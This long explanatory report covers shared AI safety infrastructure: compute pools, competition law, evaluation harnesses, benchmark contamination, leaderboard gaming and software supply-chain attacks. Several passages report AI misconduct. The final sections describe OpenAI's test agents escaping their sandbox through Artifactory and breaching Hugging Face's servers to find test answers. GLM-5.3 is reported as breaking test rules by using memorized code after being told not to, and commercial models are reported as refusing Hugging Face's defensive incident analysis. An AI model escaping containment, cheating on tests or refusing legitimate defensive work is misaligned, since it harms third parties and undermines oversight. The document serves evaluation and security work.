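EleutherAI began in 2020 as an online chat group whose members wanted to reproduce GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had kept closed. Volunteers did the early work, and companies lent computers. In 2022 the group released the weights of GPT-NeoX-20B, which it had trained on chips from the cloud company CoreWeave. It became a non-profit institute in 2023, with donors including Stability AI and Hugging Face. Reliable current figures for its staff, volunteers and budget are hard to find.

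Its output is easier to see. It has released datasets, models and a widely used program for testing language models, which the AI Alliance included in its own testing software. It also promised NAIRR 100,000 GPU-hours (about 11 GPU-years) to help other researchers train a scientific model. That is a large gift from a small non-profit, but about a thousandth of what the Alliance hopes to collect.

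EleutherAI doesn't divide its work neatly into safety and other research, so a percentage for safety would mean little. Its Pythia project trained a series of models on the same data in the same order and published 154 snapshots of each. Scientists can use these to see when a model learns a fact or an unwanted behavior. EleutherAI researchers also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, the study of filtering information about biological threats out of training data.

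Developers who share a dataset can also share its legal problems. EleutherAI's first large dataset, the Pile, included Books3, a collection of pirated books. The site hosting Books3 removed it in 2023 after a complaint from a Danish rights group, but developers who had already trained on the Pile couldn't easily remove the books from their models. In 2025 EleutherAI and its partners released the Common Pile, made of public-domain and openly licensed text. Checking the rights first takes longer, but one group can do it for everyone who uses the data.

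### How pools go wrong

Committees can take years to set up what a company could build in months. The US government launched a task force to plan NAIRR in June 2021. It finished in April 2023, the pilot started in January 2024, and NSF announced the permanent operations centre in September 2026, more than five years after planning began. The AI Alliance launched its open data project after its first year, but in March 2026 it still listed the project's steering committee and maintainers as "coming soon".

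Large donors can gain too much influence, even without giving orders. Most of Nvidia's and Microsoft's gifts to NAIRR consist of time on their own platforms, so researchers learn to use those products and may keep paying for them. The highest membership tier in the Alliance's trade association includes a seat on the policy committee. The Alliance has used its members' combined influence to oppose California's SB 1047, a 2024 safety bill that would have put duties on developers of very large models. A member that joined for the testing tools might not agree with that position. Projects can reduce the problem by limiting any one donor's share of the money and votes, and by separating technical work from lobbying, as the Alliance partly did when it split in two.

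Pooling can also spread dual-use knowledge, which helps both defenders and attackers. EleutherAI's first goal shows how volunteers can weaken the effect of another developer's decision to keep a model closed. A consortium that publishes everything is a poor place to discuss a new way to get weapons advice from a model. The Alliance tells members never to bring confidential information into its projects, so it can't easily handle such findings.

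Sensitive work needs a pool with restricted access. NAIRR has a separate programme for research on controlled data, such as medical records. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share some information about dangerous capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, but outsiders can't see whether the sharing works. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, found very few public details about how the Forum's members exchange information.

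### What competition law permits

Companies that cooperate on safety are often rivals, and competition law restricts what rivals can agree to. In the United States, courts treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output as illegal regardless of motive. They judge most other agreements by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. Felstead applied these rules to AI companies.

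| What the companies do | Likely position in US law |
|---|---|
| Test each other's models, share reports of accidents or build a model for testing | Probably lawful, after weighing benefits and harms |
| Exchange planned prices, release dates or customer data | Risky, even without a formal agreement |
| Agree on a minimum price to pay for safety work | Illegal |
| Agree that all will pause if one model fails a safety test | Considerable risk of being automatically illegal |
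| Pause independently, without any agreement | Little risk |
| Pause because a law requires it | Lawful |

Joint testing, like the 2025 exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic, is therefore much safer legally than a joint pause. Felstead thinks fear of a lawsuit may deter companies even from cooperation that courts would allow. The US competition agencies made this problem worse in December 2024 by withdrawing their general guidelines on how rivals can work together.

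A 1993 law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, offers some protection to joint research. Following Felstead's account of it, companies planning a joint safety project could take these steps:

1. Write a contract that limits the project to research, testing or technical standards, since the law's main protection covers work done under a contract.
2. Keep prices, sales, customers and release dates out of the discussions unless the research truly needs them.
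3. Leave each company free to decide what to sell and when.
4. Notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission. If the companies later lose a lawsuit, they may then owe only the actual damages instead of three times that amount.
5. For an unusual project, ask the Justice Department to review the plan in advance.

None of this gives complete immunity, because customers and competitors can still sue. The 1993 law also doesn't protect agreements to limit output, so Felstead suggests a narrow exception for safety pauses that are temporary, open to review and tied to a specific danger. He also supports an exemption for sharing information about serious AI risks, modelled on a 2015 law for cybersecurity threats.

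Open projects that exchange no confidential information give members fewer chances to collude. The Alliance asks project leaders to remind participants of the competition rules at formal meetings, and taking part doesn't oblige members to use any particular technology. A small project could copy both practices with very little effort.

### A CERN for AI

The most ambitious proposal is an international AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva. European governments founded CERN in 1954 to build machines that few of them could afford alone. It now has about two dozen member countries, which pay according to national income and each have one vote on its council.

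People use the phrase "CERN for AI" for quite different plans. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) considered a joint safety research project with a large supply of computing power and access to advanced models. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed that one international body develop the most advanced AI while governments stop everyone else from doing so. Some European politicians mainly want a public laboratory that can compete with American and Chinese companies.

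Many countries can't afford to train or study a leading model alone, but a group of them could fund a joint laboratory to do it. Public funding would also pay for safety research that companies neglect, and members could see the results without depending on a private supplier. If the laboratory replaced several competing projects, it might also slow the AI race. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of such a race, fewer teams meant less risk of disaster.

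But a new laboratory adds another team to the race unless it replaces existing ones. To get the benefit of pooling, governments would have to shut down or merge existing projects, and companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars would resist. The United States and China would also have to trust each other with a technology that both consider vital to their armies.

The comparison with CERN is weakest on rivalry, because nobody gains much military or commercial advantage by finding a particle first. Physicists can therefore publish their results and let visitors from many countries work on the machines. An AI laboratory that did the same with its most capable models would spread dangerous skills. If it kept the models secret, it would lose much of the openness that makes CERN attractive. A shared laboratory might also move too slowly, since AI chips become outdated within a few years, while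 a particle accelerator can stay useful for decades.

A laboratory limited to safety research avoids some of these problems. Better tests and safeguards are useful to every country, and sharing them usually gives away less than sharing a leading model. But Ho and colleagues warned that the laboratory could draw safety researchers away from the companies that build the most advanced systems, and that those companies might refuse access to their models for security or commercial reasons. The laboratory could partly get around such refusals by studying open-weight models, which it could do without anyone's permission.

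## Sharing evaluation tools and keeping results reliable

Tests are well suited to sharing because one group can write them and everyone can use them. But two teams can give the same test to the same model and get very different scores. In June 2023, Hugging Face compared three programs that ran MMLU, a popular set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Meta's LLaMA-65B scored 63.6% with the program from the test's creators and 48.8% with EleutherAI's. Another open model, Falcon-40B, scored 55.8% and 52.7% with the same two programs, so which model ranked higher depended on the program used.

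The programs used the same questions but scored the answers differently. The original program checked which of the letters A, B, C and D the model assigned the highest probability. EleutherAI's program compared the probabilities of the full text of each answer. EleutherAI later changed its program to match the original.

### How an evaluation harness works

An evaluation harness is software that runs tests on a model and scores the answers in a fixed way. One of the most widely used is the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, which the institute develops with Meridian Labs. A test in Inspect works like this:

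1. **Task:** The tester chooses a set of samples. Each has an input, such as a question, and a target, such as the right answer.
2. **Prompt:** The harness turns each sample into a message to the model. It can add instructions or shuffle the answers to a multiple-choice question in a repeatable way.
3. **Tools:** If the task requires actions, the model gets tools such as a command line or web search. The harness runs the model's commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that is supposed to keep them away from real systems. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had first escaped from a test.
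4. **Limits:** The tester caps the number of messages, tokens or attempts, the time or the cost.
5. **Scoring:** A scorer compares the answer with the target. Simple text matching would mark "3+2x" wrong if the target were "2x+3", so the tester can have a model judge whether the two are equivalent.
6. **Report:** The harness calculates the overall score and saves a log, so that people can read what the model did on each sample.

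A small change at any step can affect the score. One of Inspect's examples is a hacking challenge in which the model looks for a hidden piece of text and can submit up to three answers. If each answer had an independent 20% chance of being right, the model would succeed 49% of the time with three answers and 89% of the time with ten.

When a test in Inspect uses a model as the grader, the tested model grades its own answers unless the tester picks another model, and testers can easily overlook this choice. A model that confidently gives a wrong answer may also accept it when grading.

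### The main shared tools

Inspect works with more than 20 providers of hosted models and with open models on the tester's own computers. It comes with over 200 ready-made tests. According to Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.22.0*, a London non-profit maintains this collection and now accepts code only from contributors it has approved. Anyone else can report a fault and upload logs that show it, or list their own test in a public register. Restricting contributors slows the collection's growth, but a mistake in a shared test can spoil the results of everyone who uses it.

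EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness is older and best suited to question-and-answer tests. Many of its tests use the probability the model assigns to each possible answer. Testers can always get these probabilities from open weights, but many hosted services don't reveal them. Hugging Face used the harness to rank thousands of open models on its Open LLM Leaderboard, which it retired in 2025.

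In December 2024, the industry group MLCommons launched AILuminate, a safety benchmark with about 24,000 prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard, from violent crime to bad medical advice. Unlike a harness, which lets the tester choose the questions, AILuminate fixes the questions, the grading and the meaning of the result. Each system gets one of five grades, from "Poor" to "Excellent".

| Tool | What it standardises | What can still differ between users |
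|---|---|---|
| Inspect | The format of tests, tools, sandboxes, limits and logs | Which tests they run, and the limits and grader they choose |
| EleutherAI's harness | The wording of questions, the worked examples before them and the scoring rule | The version of the test and the settings for running the model |
| AILuminate | The prompts, the grader and the final grades | The safeguards around the model |

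Most AILuminate grades depend on a comparison with reference models. A system graded "Good" produces between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many unsafe answers as the reference. "Excellent" requires fewer than one unsafe answer in 1,000, regardless of how the reference models perform. A buyer can understand these grades without knowing about prompts or scorers. But an open model's grade applies only to the version MLCommons tested, not to copies that others have altered.

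### How public tests wear out

When a test is public, anyone can look for mistakes in it, run it on their own model and check somebody else's score. But its questions can end up in the data that developers use to train new models. This is called contamination, and it inflates scores. It often happens by accident, because developers collect training text from websites where people post and discuss test questions. A developer can also train a model on questions very similar to those in the test, which is hard to tell apart from ordinary training.

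Researchers at Scale AI measured this effect in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They wrote about 1,200 new problems to match a popular public test in style and difficulty. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems than on the public test, while the best models of the time did about equally well on both. Because the effect differed so much between models, subtracting the same number of points from every score wouldn't correct for it.

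A model can also have an unfair advantage on a test that has never leaked. The security firm Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). A model that remembers the original program can find the planted flaw by comparing the two versions. This wouldn't help it find a flaw that was already in the original, so the test may overestimate how dangerous the model is.

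Cutting off internet access doesn't solve this problem, because the code is already in the model's weights. In separate tests, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output memorized code, but it repeatedly did. Irregular had seen closed models use memorized code too. It advised testers to check whether a model followed the rules as well as whether it got the right answer.

Public tests can also become too easy. When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it found no public test of building exploits hard enough to measure the model. Researchers published two harder tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, soon afterwards. Ho (2026) warned in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* that tests near their maximum score can hide real differences between models. On CyberGym, an older test, Z.ai reported similar scores for GLM-5.3 (84.5%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6%), but on ExploitGym, GPT-5.6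 Sol solved about twice as many tasks as GLM-5.3.

### Hidden questions, rotating questions and trusted testers

Testers have three main ways to protect a test, and each makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

| Remedy | How it helps | What it costs in openness |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden questions | Developers can't train on questions they have never seen | Outsiders can't find wrong answers or badly worded questions |
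| Rotating questions | By the time a question leaks, the testers have replaced it | Outsiders can check old questions but not current ones, and scores from different rounds aren't directly comparable |
| Trusted testers | Experts can use secret tests and see confidential information about the model | The public has to rely on the testers' conclusions |

MLCommons lets developers practise on about half of the prompts in its AILuminate benchmark and keeps the other half hidden for official grades. If a system does much better on the public half, its developer has probably trained it for the test.

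Hiding a test's questions protects it only if the organisation that keeps them strictly limits who sees them. Epoch AI kept most of FrontierMath, its hard mathematics test, from the public. But OpenAI had paid for the test and could see most of the problems and solutions, which Epoch AI disclosed only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, and Epoch AI held some back from OpenAI as a check, but many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the arrangement.

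Hidden questions are easier to protect when the model is open. To test a closed model, you normally have to send the questions to the provider, which could record them. With open weights, you can run the whole test on a machine that isn't connected to the internet.

LiveBench, launched in 2024, uses rotating questions drawn from recent sources such as mathematics competitions and news articles. Someone has to keep writing and checking new questions. A new set may be harder or easier than the last, so testers have to run older models on the new questions to compare scores over time. They can always do this with models whose weights they have downloaded, but a provider may have retired an older hosted model.

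Trusted testers can learn the most, but their independence is hard to guarantee. Brundage and colleagues argue that public reports rarely give the exact conditions of a test or show whether a company softened or withheld bad results. They want audit findings to expire automatically when the model or its safeguards change significantly. They define four levels of assurance for audits and say the best current practice reaches only the lowest. The two highest aren't yet feasible.

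Tests on dangerous subjects can themselves be a risk. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) warn in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that working together on tests for weapons knowledge could leak sensitive information. They think rivals can more safely cooperate on shared protocols. Evaluators could sensibly publish the harness and testing procedure but give the most dangerous questions only to trusted testers. For ordinary coding or mathematics tests, rotating the questions preserves more openness than restricting access to them.

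### Why GLM-5.3's scores are hard to compare

Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 shows how much test conditions can vary even when developers use the same public tests. It gives scores on 16 tests, with notes on how Z.ai ran most of them. The notes name outside organisations, including Artificial Analysis and Proximal, for only three tests. Z.ai ran many of the others with its own choice of settings in Claude Code, a coding tool from its competitor Anthropic.

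The time limits on ExploitGym had a particularly large effect. Z.ai reported results for limits of two and six hours. It calculated each model's writing time from its normal token speed, then added the time spent on other work. It used 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3, so GLM-5.3 could write almost three times as much within the same limit. The table shows how much each model could have written if it had spent all its time writing.

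| Model and time limit | Maximum tokens | Tasks solved, out of 869 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3, 2 hours | 828,000 | 105 |
| Kimi K3, 2 hours | 288,000 | 36 |
| Kimi K3, 6 hours | 864,000 | 70 |

GLM-5.3 solved nearly three times as many tasks as Kimi K3 under the same time limit, but only one and a half times as many when both used roughly the same amount of text. The first comparison is useful to someone who needs a result quickly, and the second gives a better idea of the models' skill. People who download the weights can't use either comparison to predict how fast the model will run, because that depends on their own computers.

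Z.ai also replaced some checks against cheating. PostTrainBench tests whether a model can train another model without help from outside AI services. Its original check searched the code for certain patterns, but Z.ai found that this wrongly flagged solutions that used OpenAI's software library to reach a model on the same machine. So Z.ai had an AI agent inspect the solutions instead, and made a similar change to one task in SWE-Marathon, another test.

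These changes may well have made the tests more accurate. But Z.ai didn't report how often the old and new checks disagreed, so readers can't tell how much the changes affected the scores. The omission matters more because Irregular found that GLM-5.3 sometimes breaks a test's rules to reach the right answer.

The CyberGym score is hard to interpret for a different reason. A model has to trigger a known bug, and some levels of the test give it more information about the bug than others. noze pointed out that in the test's original paper, one model succeeded 3.45% of the time with the least information and 17.12% with the most. Z.ai's notes don't give the level for GLM-5.3's 84.5%. On 18 August, four days after the launch, the score wasn't on the test creators' leaderboard, although three earlier GLM models were.

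Z.ai's table gives Kimi K3 a score of 32.2% on ExploitBench, which matches the 32% that CAISI measured. The match may not be independent confirmation, because Z.ai's notes describe only how it tested GLM-5.3. Z.ai may have taken the Kimi K3 figure from someone else's published results.

Readers can find most of these problems only because Z.ai described its methods. If it had published only the scores, they would have been harder to criticise but less useful. The safest way to compare models is to use scores from one tester who ran them all in the same way.

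### How much chance affects a score

Even with identical set-ups, two models' scores can differ by chance. In tests by Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of its attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview did so in 56. If each model made 410 attempts, their success rates were 12.2% and 13.7%.

The standard error estimates how much this difference would typically vary if Anthropic repeated the test. For two success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each from *n* independent attempts, it is:

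√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*]

The standard error here is √[(0.122 × 0.878 + 0.137 × 0.863)/410], or about 2.3 points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the measured difference, so Mythos Preview could be anywhere from about 3 points worse than GLM-5.3 to about 6 points better. If the two models were equally good, about half of all such tests would show a gap at least this large.

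The test was too small to show whether the models are equally good. Anthropic would have needed roughly 8,200 attempts with each model, 20 times as many as it made, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 1.5 points.

The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the formula assumes that attempts are independent. A model's repeated attempts at the same task tend to have similar results. It may succeed nearly every time on an easy bug and never on a hard one. Ten attempts at one bug are therefore weaker evidence of the model's general ability than one attempt at each of ten bugs.

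Suppose the 410 attempts were ten at each of 41 bugs, the number in ExploitBench. If attempts at the same bug have correlation *r*, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 9*r*).

| Correlation between attempts at the same bug | Equivalent number of independent attempts | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 410 | 2.3 points |
| 0.2 | 146 | 3.9 points |
| 0.5 | 75 | 5.5 points |
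| 1 (always the same result) | 41 | 7.4 points |

Comparing the models bug by bug can recover some of this lost precision. If the same bugs are easy for both, differences in difficulty largely cancel out. But outsiders can make this comparison only if the tester publishes the results for each task, not just a total such as "50 out of 410".

Repeated attempts are still worthwhile, because a single attempt can succeed or fail by luck. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of its 70 hacking tasks, for a total of 350 attempts per model. But the sample size for estimating how a model would do on other tasks is only 70.

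### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results that August. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards around their models so the tests could run.

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and found that they were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They were worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting some kinds of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions meant to test whether a model makes up facts. OpenAI's models answered more of these questions but also got more wrong.

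Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models in most tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with simulated misuse, such as making drugs or planning a terrorist attack. Every model except o3 showed some tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

According to Felstead, a major advantage of cross-testing is its ability to reveal blind spots unique to one lab. The 2025 results suggest that it can, since each company published unflattering findings about some of its own models as well as its rival's. But a company may design its tests around its own models' weaknesses, which could favor or disadvantage a rival's models. The results also don't rank the models fairly overall, because the two companies used different tests.

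Neither company appears to have published a second exchange. The results are now mainly useful as an example, because both companies have replaced the tested models. Cross-testing closed models takes cooperation from both sides, especially if the tester wants some safeguards switched off. Anthropic didn't need Z.ai's permission to test GLM-5.3, because it could download the weights.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

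Leaderboards rank models by their test results, which gives developers a strong incentive to find ways to move up. Singh and colleagues studied one of the best known, Chatbot Arena, in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). Visitors to the site type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMArena, which runs the site, calculates each model's rating from these votes.

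"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that a few companies could privately test many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good, chance alone would have put the highest rating about two standard errors above the true one, or about 20 points too high with a standard error of 10 points. Meta's versions surely differed in quality, so part of any gain was real, but readers of the leaderboard couldn't tell how much.

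Large companies also got more data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. This data helps developers train models for the kinds of requests visitors make. In one experiment, adding it to a model's training raised the model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%.

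LMArena disputed parts of the study. It rejected the proposals to limit private testing and publish the scores of unreleased versions, arguing that the public couldn't try those versions. It was more open to showing models to visitors at more equal rates and said it would develop a new way of choosing which models to show.

LMArena had already tightened its rules earlier that month. Meta had reached second place with a version of Llama 4 Maverick that was customised for conversation and wasn't available to download. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd. LMArena has since become a company that sells evaluations to AI developers, so some of the companies it ranks are now its customers.

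A user choosing an open model should check that the leaderboard entry is for the weights they can download. It also helps to know how many versions the developer tried, though few disclose this.

### What others need to repeat a result

To repeat a result, an outsider needs much more than the name of the model and the test. A developer or tester should publish:

- **The exact model:** This means a fingerprint of the weight files or, for a hosted model, the version and the dates of the test.
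- **The harness:** People need its version number and any changes to the test, including its checks against cheating.
- **The settings:** These include the prompts, tools and limits, and how much randomness the model used in its answers.
- **The attempts:** The report should give the number for each task and explain whether the score is an average or the best result.
- **The grader:** If a model did the grading, others need to know which one. Z.ai used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to grade one of its tests, so nobody could repeat that test exactly if OpenAI withdrew the model.
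- **The individual results:** Scores for each task let others calculate the uncertainty, and transcripts let them look for cheating.

CAISI comes closer to this standard than most developers. Its report on GLM-5.2 includes standard errors, 95% confidence intervals and an appendix on its methods. But testers may need to share transcripts of successful attacks only with trusted reviewers, because the transcripts could help attackers.

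Open weights let outsiders repeat a test on exactly the same model years later. With a fully open model, they can also search the training data for the test questions. Ai2 made this easier in 2025 with OLMoTrace, a tool that takes seconds to find passages in the training data that match an answer from one of its OLMo models. If researchers find a leaked test, they can remove it from the data and retrain a small version of the model to see how much the score falls.

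Such searches can miss reworded or translated questions. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on reworded test questions. It matched the much larger GPT-4 on those tests, and the usual search for overlapping text didn't detect the reworded questions. A clean search result is therefore good evidence against direct copying but weaker evidence against contamination in general.

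Checking results also takes people's time, and AI can add to that work by producing many false leads. According to noze, CyberGym used AI to look for unknown flaws in 60 software projects. The search produced 759 crashes, but people who reviewed them by hand found only nine separate, previously unknown flaws, or about one for every 84 crashes.

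## Securing shared repositories and software

A researcher repeating someone else's test on an open model usually downloads the model, the test and the software to run them from a few public sites. Hugging Face hosts models and datasets, while PyPI, the main registry for the Python programming language, hosts software packages. Without these sites, developers would each have to run their own download service, which users would then have to find.

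A harmful file on a popular site spreads as quickly as a useful one. OpenSSF's *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* forecast that the main software registries would serve more than 10 trillion downloads in 2026. In a supply-chain attack, someone reaches thousands of organisations by altering software they all rely on, without attacking each one. The developer Martin Alderson, quoted by Willison (2026), pointed out that Hugging Face is especially hard to defend because many of its services run models and code that strangers have uploaded.

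### Where someone can alter a model

A model passes through several places on its way to a user, and an attacker can interfere at each one:

1. On the developer's computers, training depends on many packages written by other people. Malware in one of them could change the weights before release, or steal the key that the developer uses to upload files.
2. During the upload, anyone who has that key can replace the developer's files with their own.
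3. At the repository, servers open uploaded files to show previews and make them searchable. A malicious file can exploit a flaw in those servers, and the attacker may then be able to reach other people's files.
4. Volunteers publish compressed versions of popular models, and companies keep local copies. Whoever makes a copy can change it.
5. On the user's computer, the program that loads the model may run code that came with it. That program also depends on packages of its own.

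### The LiteLLM attack

LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets a program use models from many providers through a single interface. People and automated systems install it 15 to 20 million times a week. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two versions containing malware to PyPI. The malware collected passwords, cloud keys and other secrets and sent them to the attackers.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traced the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that the project ran while preparing its releases. Attackers had already compromised Trivy and apparently used it to steal LiteLLM's publishing credentials.

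PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions. The first warning arrived 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI blocked the package 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload. LiteLLM put the exposure at about 40 minutes, and Willison reported a separate count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. The three accounts don't explain the difference.

Neither download count measures how many people were exposed. One company's automated systems might download a package hundreds of times, while a single download might end up in a product with many users. The separate count also identified 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which would have accepted a malicious version, so some victims may never have heard of LiteLLM.

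Users also couldn't rely on the project's own pages for warnings. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) described how hundreds of bots filled the public discussion of the malware with spam before someone using the owner's account closed the discussion. FutureSearch had reported the malware directly to PyPI, which could block the package without the owner's help.

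LiteLLM paused new releases for six days, until 30 March, while it checked its earlier releases and rebuilt its publishing system. That is a modest delay for a project, but anyone who had installed the malware had to replace every password and key on the affected computer.

### Seven protective steps

The table lists the main protections in the order a model's developer and users would normally need them. The last column gives rough estimates.

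| Step | What it prevents | What it misses | How much it slows work |
|---|---|---|---|
| File formats that can't run code | A weights file that starts a program when someone opens it | Harmful changes to the weights, or code stored beside them | Minutes to convert a model once |
| Signed files | Changes to a file after the developer signs it | Malware added before signing; stolen signing keys | Seconds or minutes per download |
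| A record of origin | Fake releases made outside the developer's usual process | Malware that gets into that process | Hours or days to set up, then very little |
| Pinned software versions | Automatic installation of a malicious update | Flaws in the chosen version | Regular work to review updates |
| Scanning | Known malware and accidentally published keys | New malware and hidden behaviour in the weights | Minutes per file, plus time spent on false alarms |
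| Isolation | Access from a harmful program to the rest of the computer | Flaws in the barrier | Hours or days to set up; some tools stop working |
| Limits on what test systems can reach | Contact with outside systems | Indirect routes through permitted services | Potentially the most, since many tasks need outside files |

Many older models use pickle, a Python file format that can contain instructions as well as data. Opening an untrusted pickle file can run an attacker's program. Safetensors, a format developed by Hugging Face, stores a model's weights as plain numbers with a short description. Switching to Safetensors is an easy improvement, but it doesn't help users detect whether someone has trained the model to misbehave when its input contains a particular phrase.

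A signature shows that a file hasn't changed since somebody with the right key signed it, while a record of origin shows which code and release system produced the file. The LiteLLM attackers skipped the project's normal release system and uploaded their versions directly. A user who checked for a record of origin could have noticed this, even if the attackers had also stolen a signing key. For a model, the record should also name the original weights, so that users can trace a compressed or fine-tuned copy back to them.

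PyPI recommends publishing through a trusted system whose keys expire quickly, because a thief can use a long-lasting key months later. LiteLLM has since adopted this and started signing its Docker images, which bundle the program with everything it needs to run.

Pinning means choosing an exact version of each package. A lock file does this and also records a fingerprint of each file, so the installer will reject any file that has changed. PyPI estimated that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations during the attack took the latest version rather than a pinned one. LiteLLM's official Docker image pinned its packages, and its users did not receive the malware.

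Users can also wait a set period before installing any new release. PyPI gives three days as an example, which would have been long enough for LiteLLM and for telnyx, another package that the same campaign hit. PyPI blocked telnyx after 3 hours and 42 minutes. But waiting delays security fixes, so some update tools skip the wait for those. Waiting also works less well if everyone does it, because fewer people would be using a new version early enough to notice a problem. Registries would then depend more on researchers who scan new uploads.

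Scanning is worthwhile, but the Trivy case shows that a scanner can become a risk if it runs alongside valuable keys. A scanner has to read a project's code, but it doesn't need the key used to publish that code.

A small team could start with safe file formats and lock files, which might take an afternoon. It should run unfamiliar models on a machine that holds no passwords and has no internet connection. Strict limits on test systems take more work, but they are essential when the model being tested is good at hacking.

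### How OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on the ExploitGym hacking test. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The models, working as agents, weren't supposed to have internet access, but they could install packages through an internal server running Artifactory, a program that stores local copies of packages.

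The agents exploited flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet, then used exposed login keys and malicious datasets to break into Hugging Face's servers. They were trying to cheat by finding the test's answers. The dates in the table come from the technical report OpenAI published after its investigation and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
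|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through Artifactory. An OpenAI team noticed some forbidden internet access around this time. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alarm. OpenAI's on-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym but advised that they didn't need to stop the test. |
| 5 July | OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of Artifactory and shut it down. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests after making repairs. |
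| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the breach without knowing who was responsible. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data. |
| 19–20 July | A new alarm led OpenAI to evidence that its own models were involved, and it told Hugging Face. |
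| 21 July | OpenAI announced its part in the breach. |

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained the equivalent of administrator control over one group of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained passwords and keys for several internal systems. Hugging Face found no sign that they had changed any public models or datasets. According to the company's later timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets that appeared to be connected with hacking tests.

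Hugging Face discovered the breach with a system that uses a language model to pick out suspicious patterns in security records. It then closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen keys. The agents had done much of their work over a weekend, and Hugging Face also improved its alarms so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

OpenAI took nine days after the first break-in to connect it to its own tests. It had received useful warnings weeks earlier, so better alarms alone wouldn't have been enough. Somebody also had to recognise that an agent's strange use of the package server was a reason to stop the test.

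OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from that test environment. It now runs risky tests inside virtual machines, which imitate separate computers, with two independent barriers between them and the network. OpenAI is also expanding its monitoring of the models' written reasoning. If staff receive a severe alert and can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but designing a monitor is easier when the attack has already happened.

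These precautions slow research. In its July announcement, OpenAI (2026) said it was adding strict controls "at the cost of research velocity", but did not estimate the delay. It also stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July.

Test designers can make agents less likely to cheat by removing impossible tasks. The 22% of ExploitGym tasks that no model had solved made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside Artifactory. Checking that every task has a solution takes time, but it makes the test more accurate and secure.

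### What the response shows about open models for defence

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, whose providers it didn't name. The models' safeguards blocked its requests because the records were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The model helped the team work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which Hugging Face said would usually take days.

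This is good evidence that open models can help defenders. Hugging Face could start work without a provider's permission, and the stolen passwords in the records never left its systems. An attacker using an altered open model, or OpenAI's models with their safeguards off, would not have faced refusals.

The case is weaker evidence that defenders need open weights. The commercial models failed because of their safeguards, which a provider can relax for people it has vetted. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted defenders only after the breach. If Hugging Face had joined earlier, it might have analysed the records with a stronger model. OpenAI might also have spotted the name of its own Artifactory server in the records and found the cause sooner, if somebody had looked.

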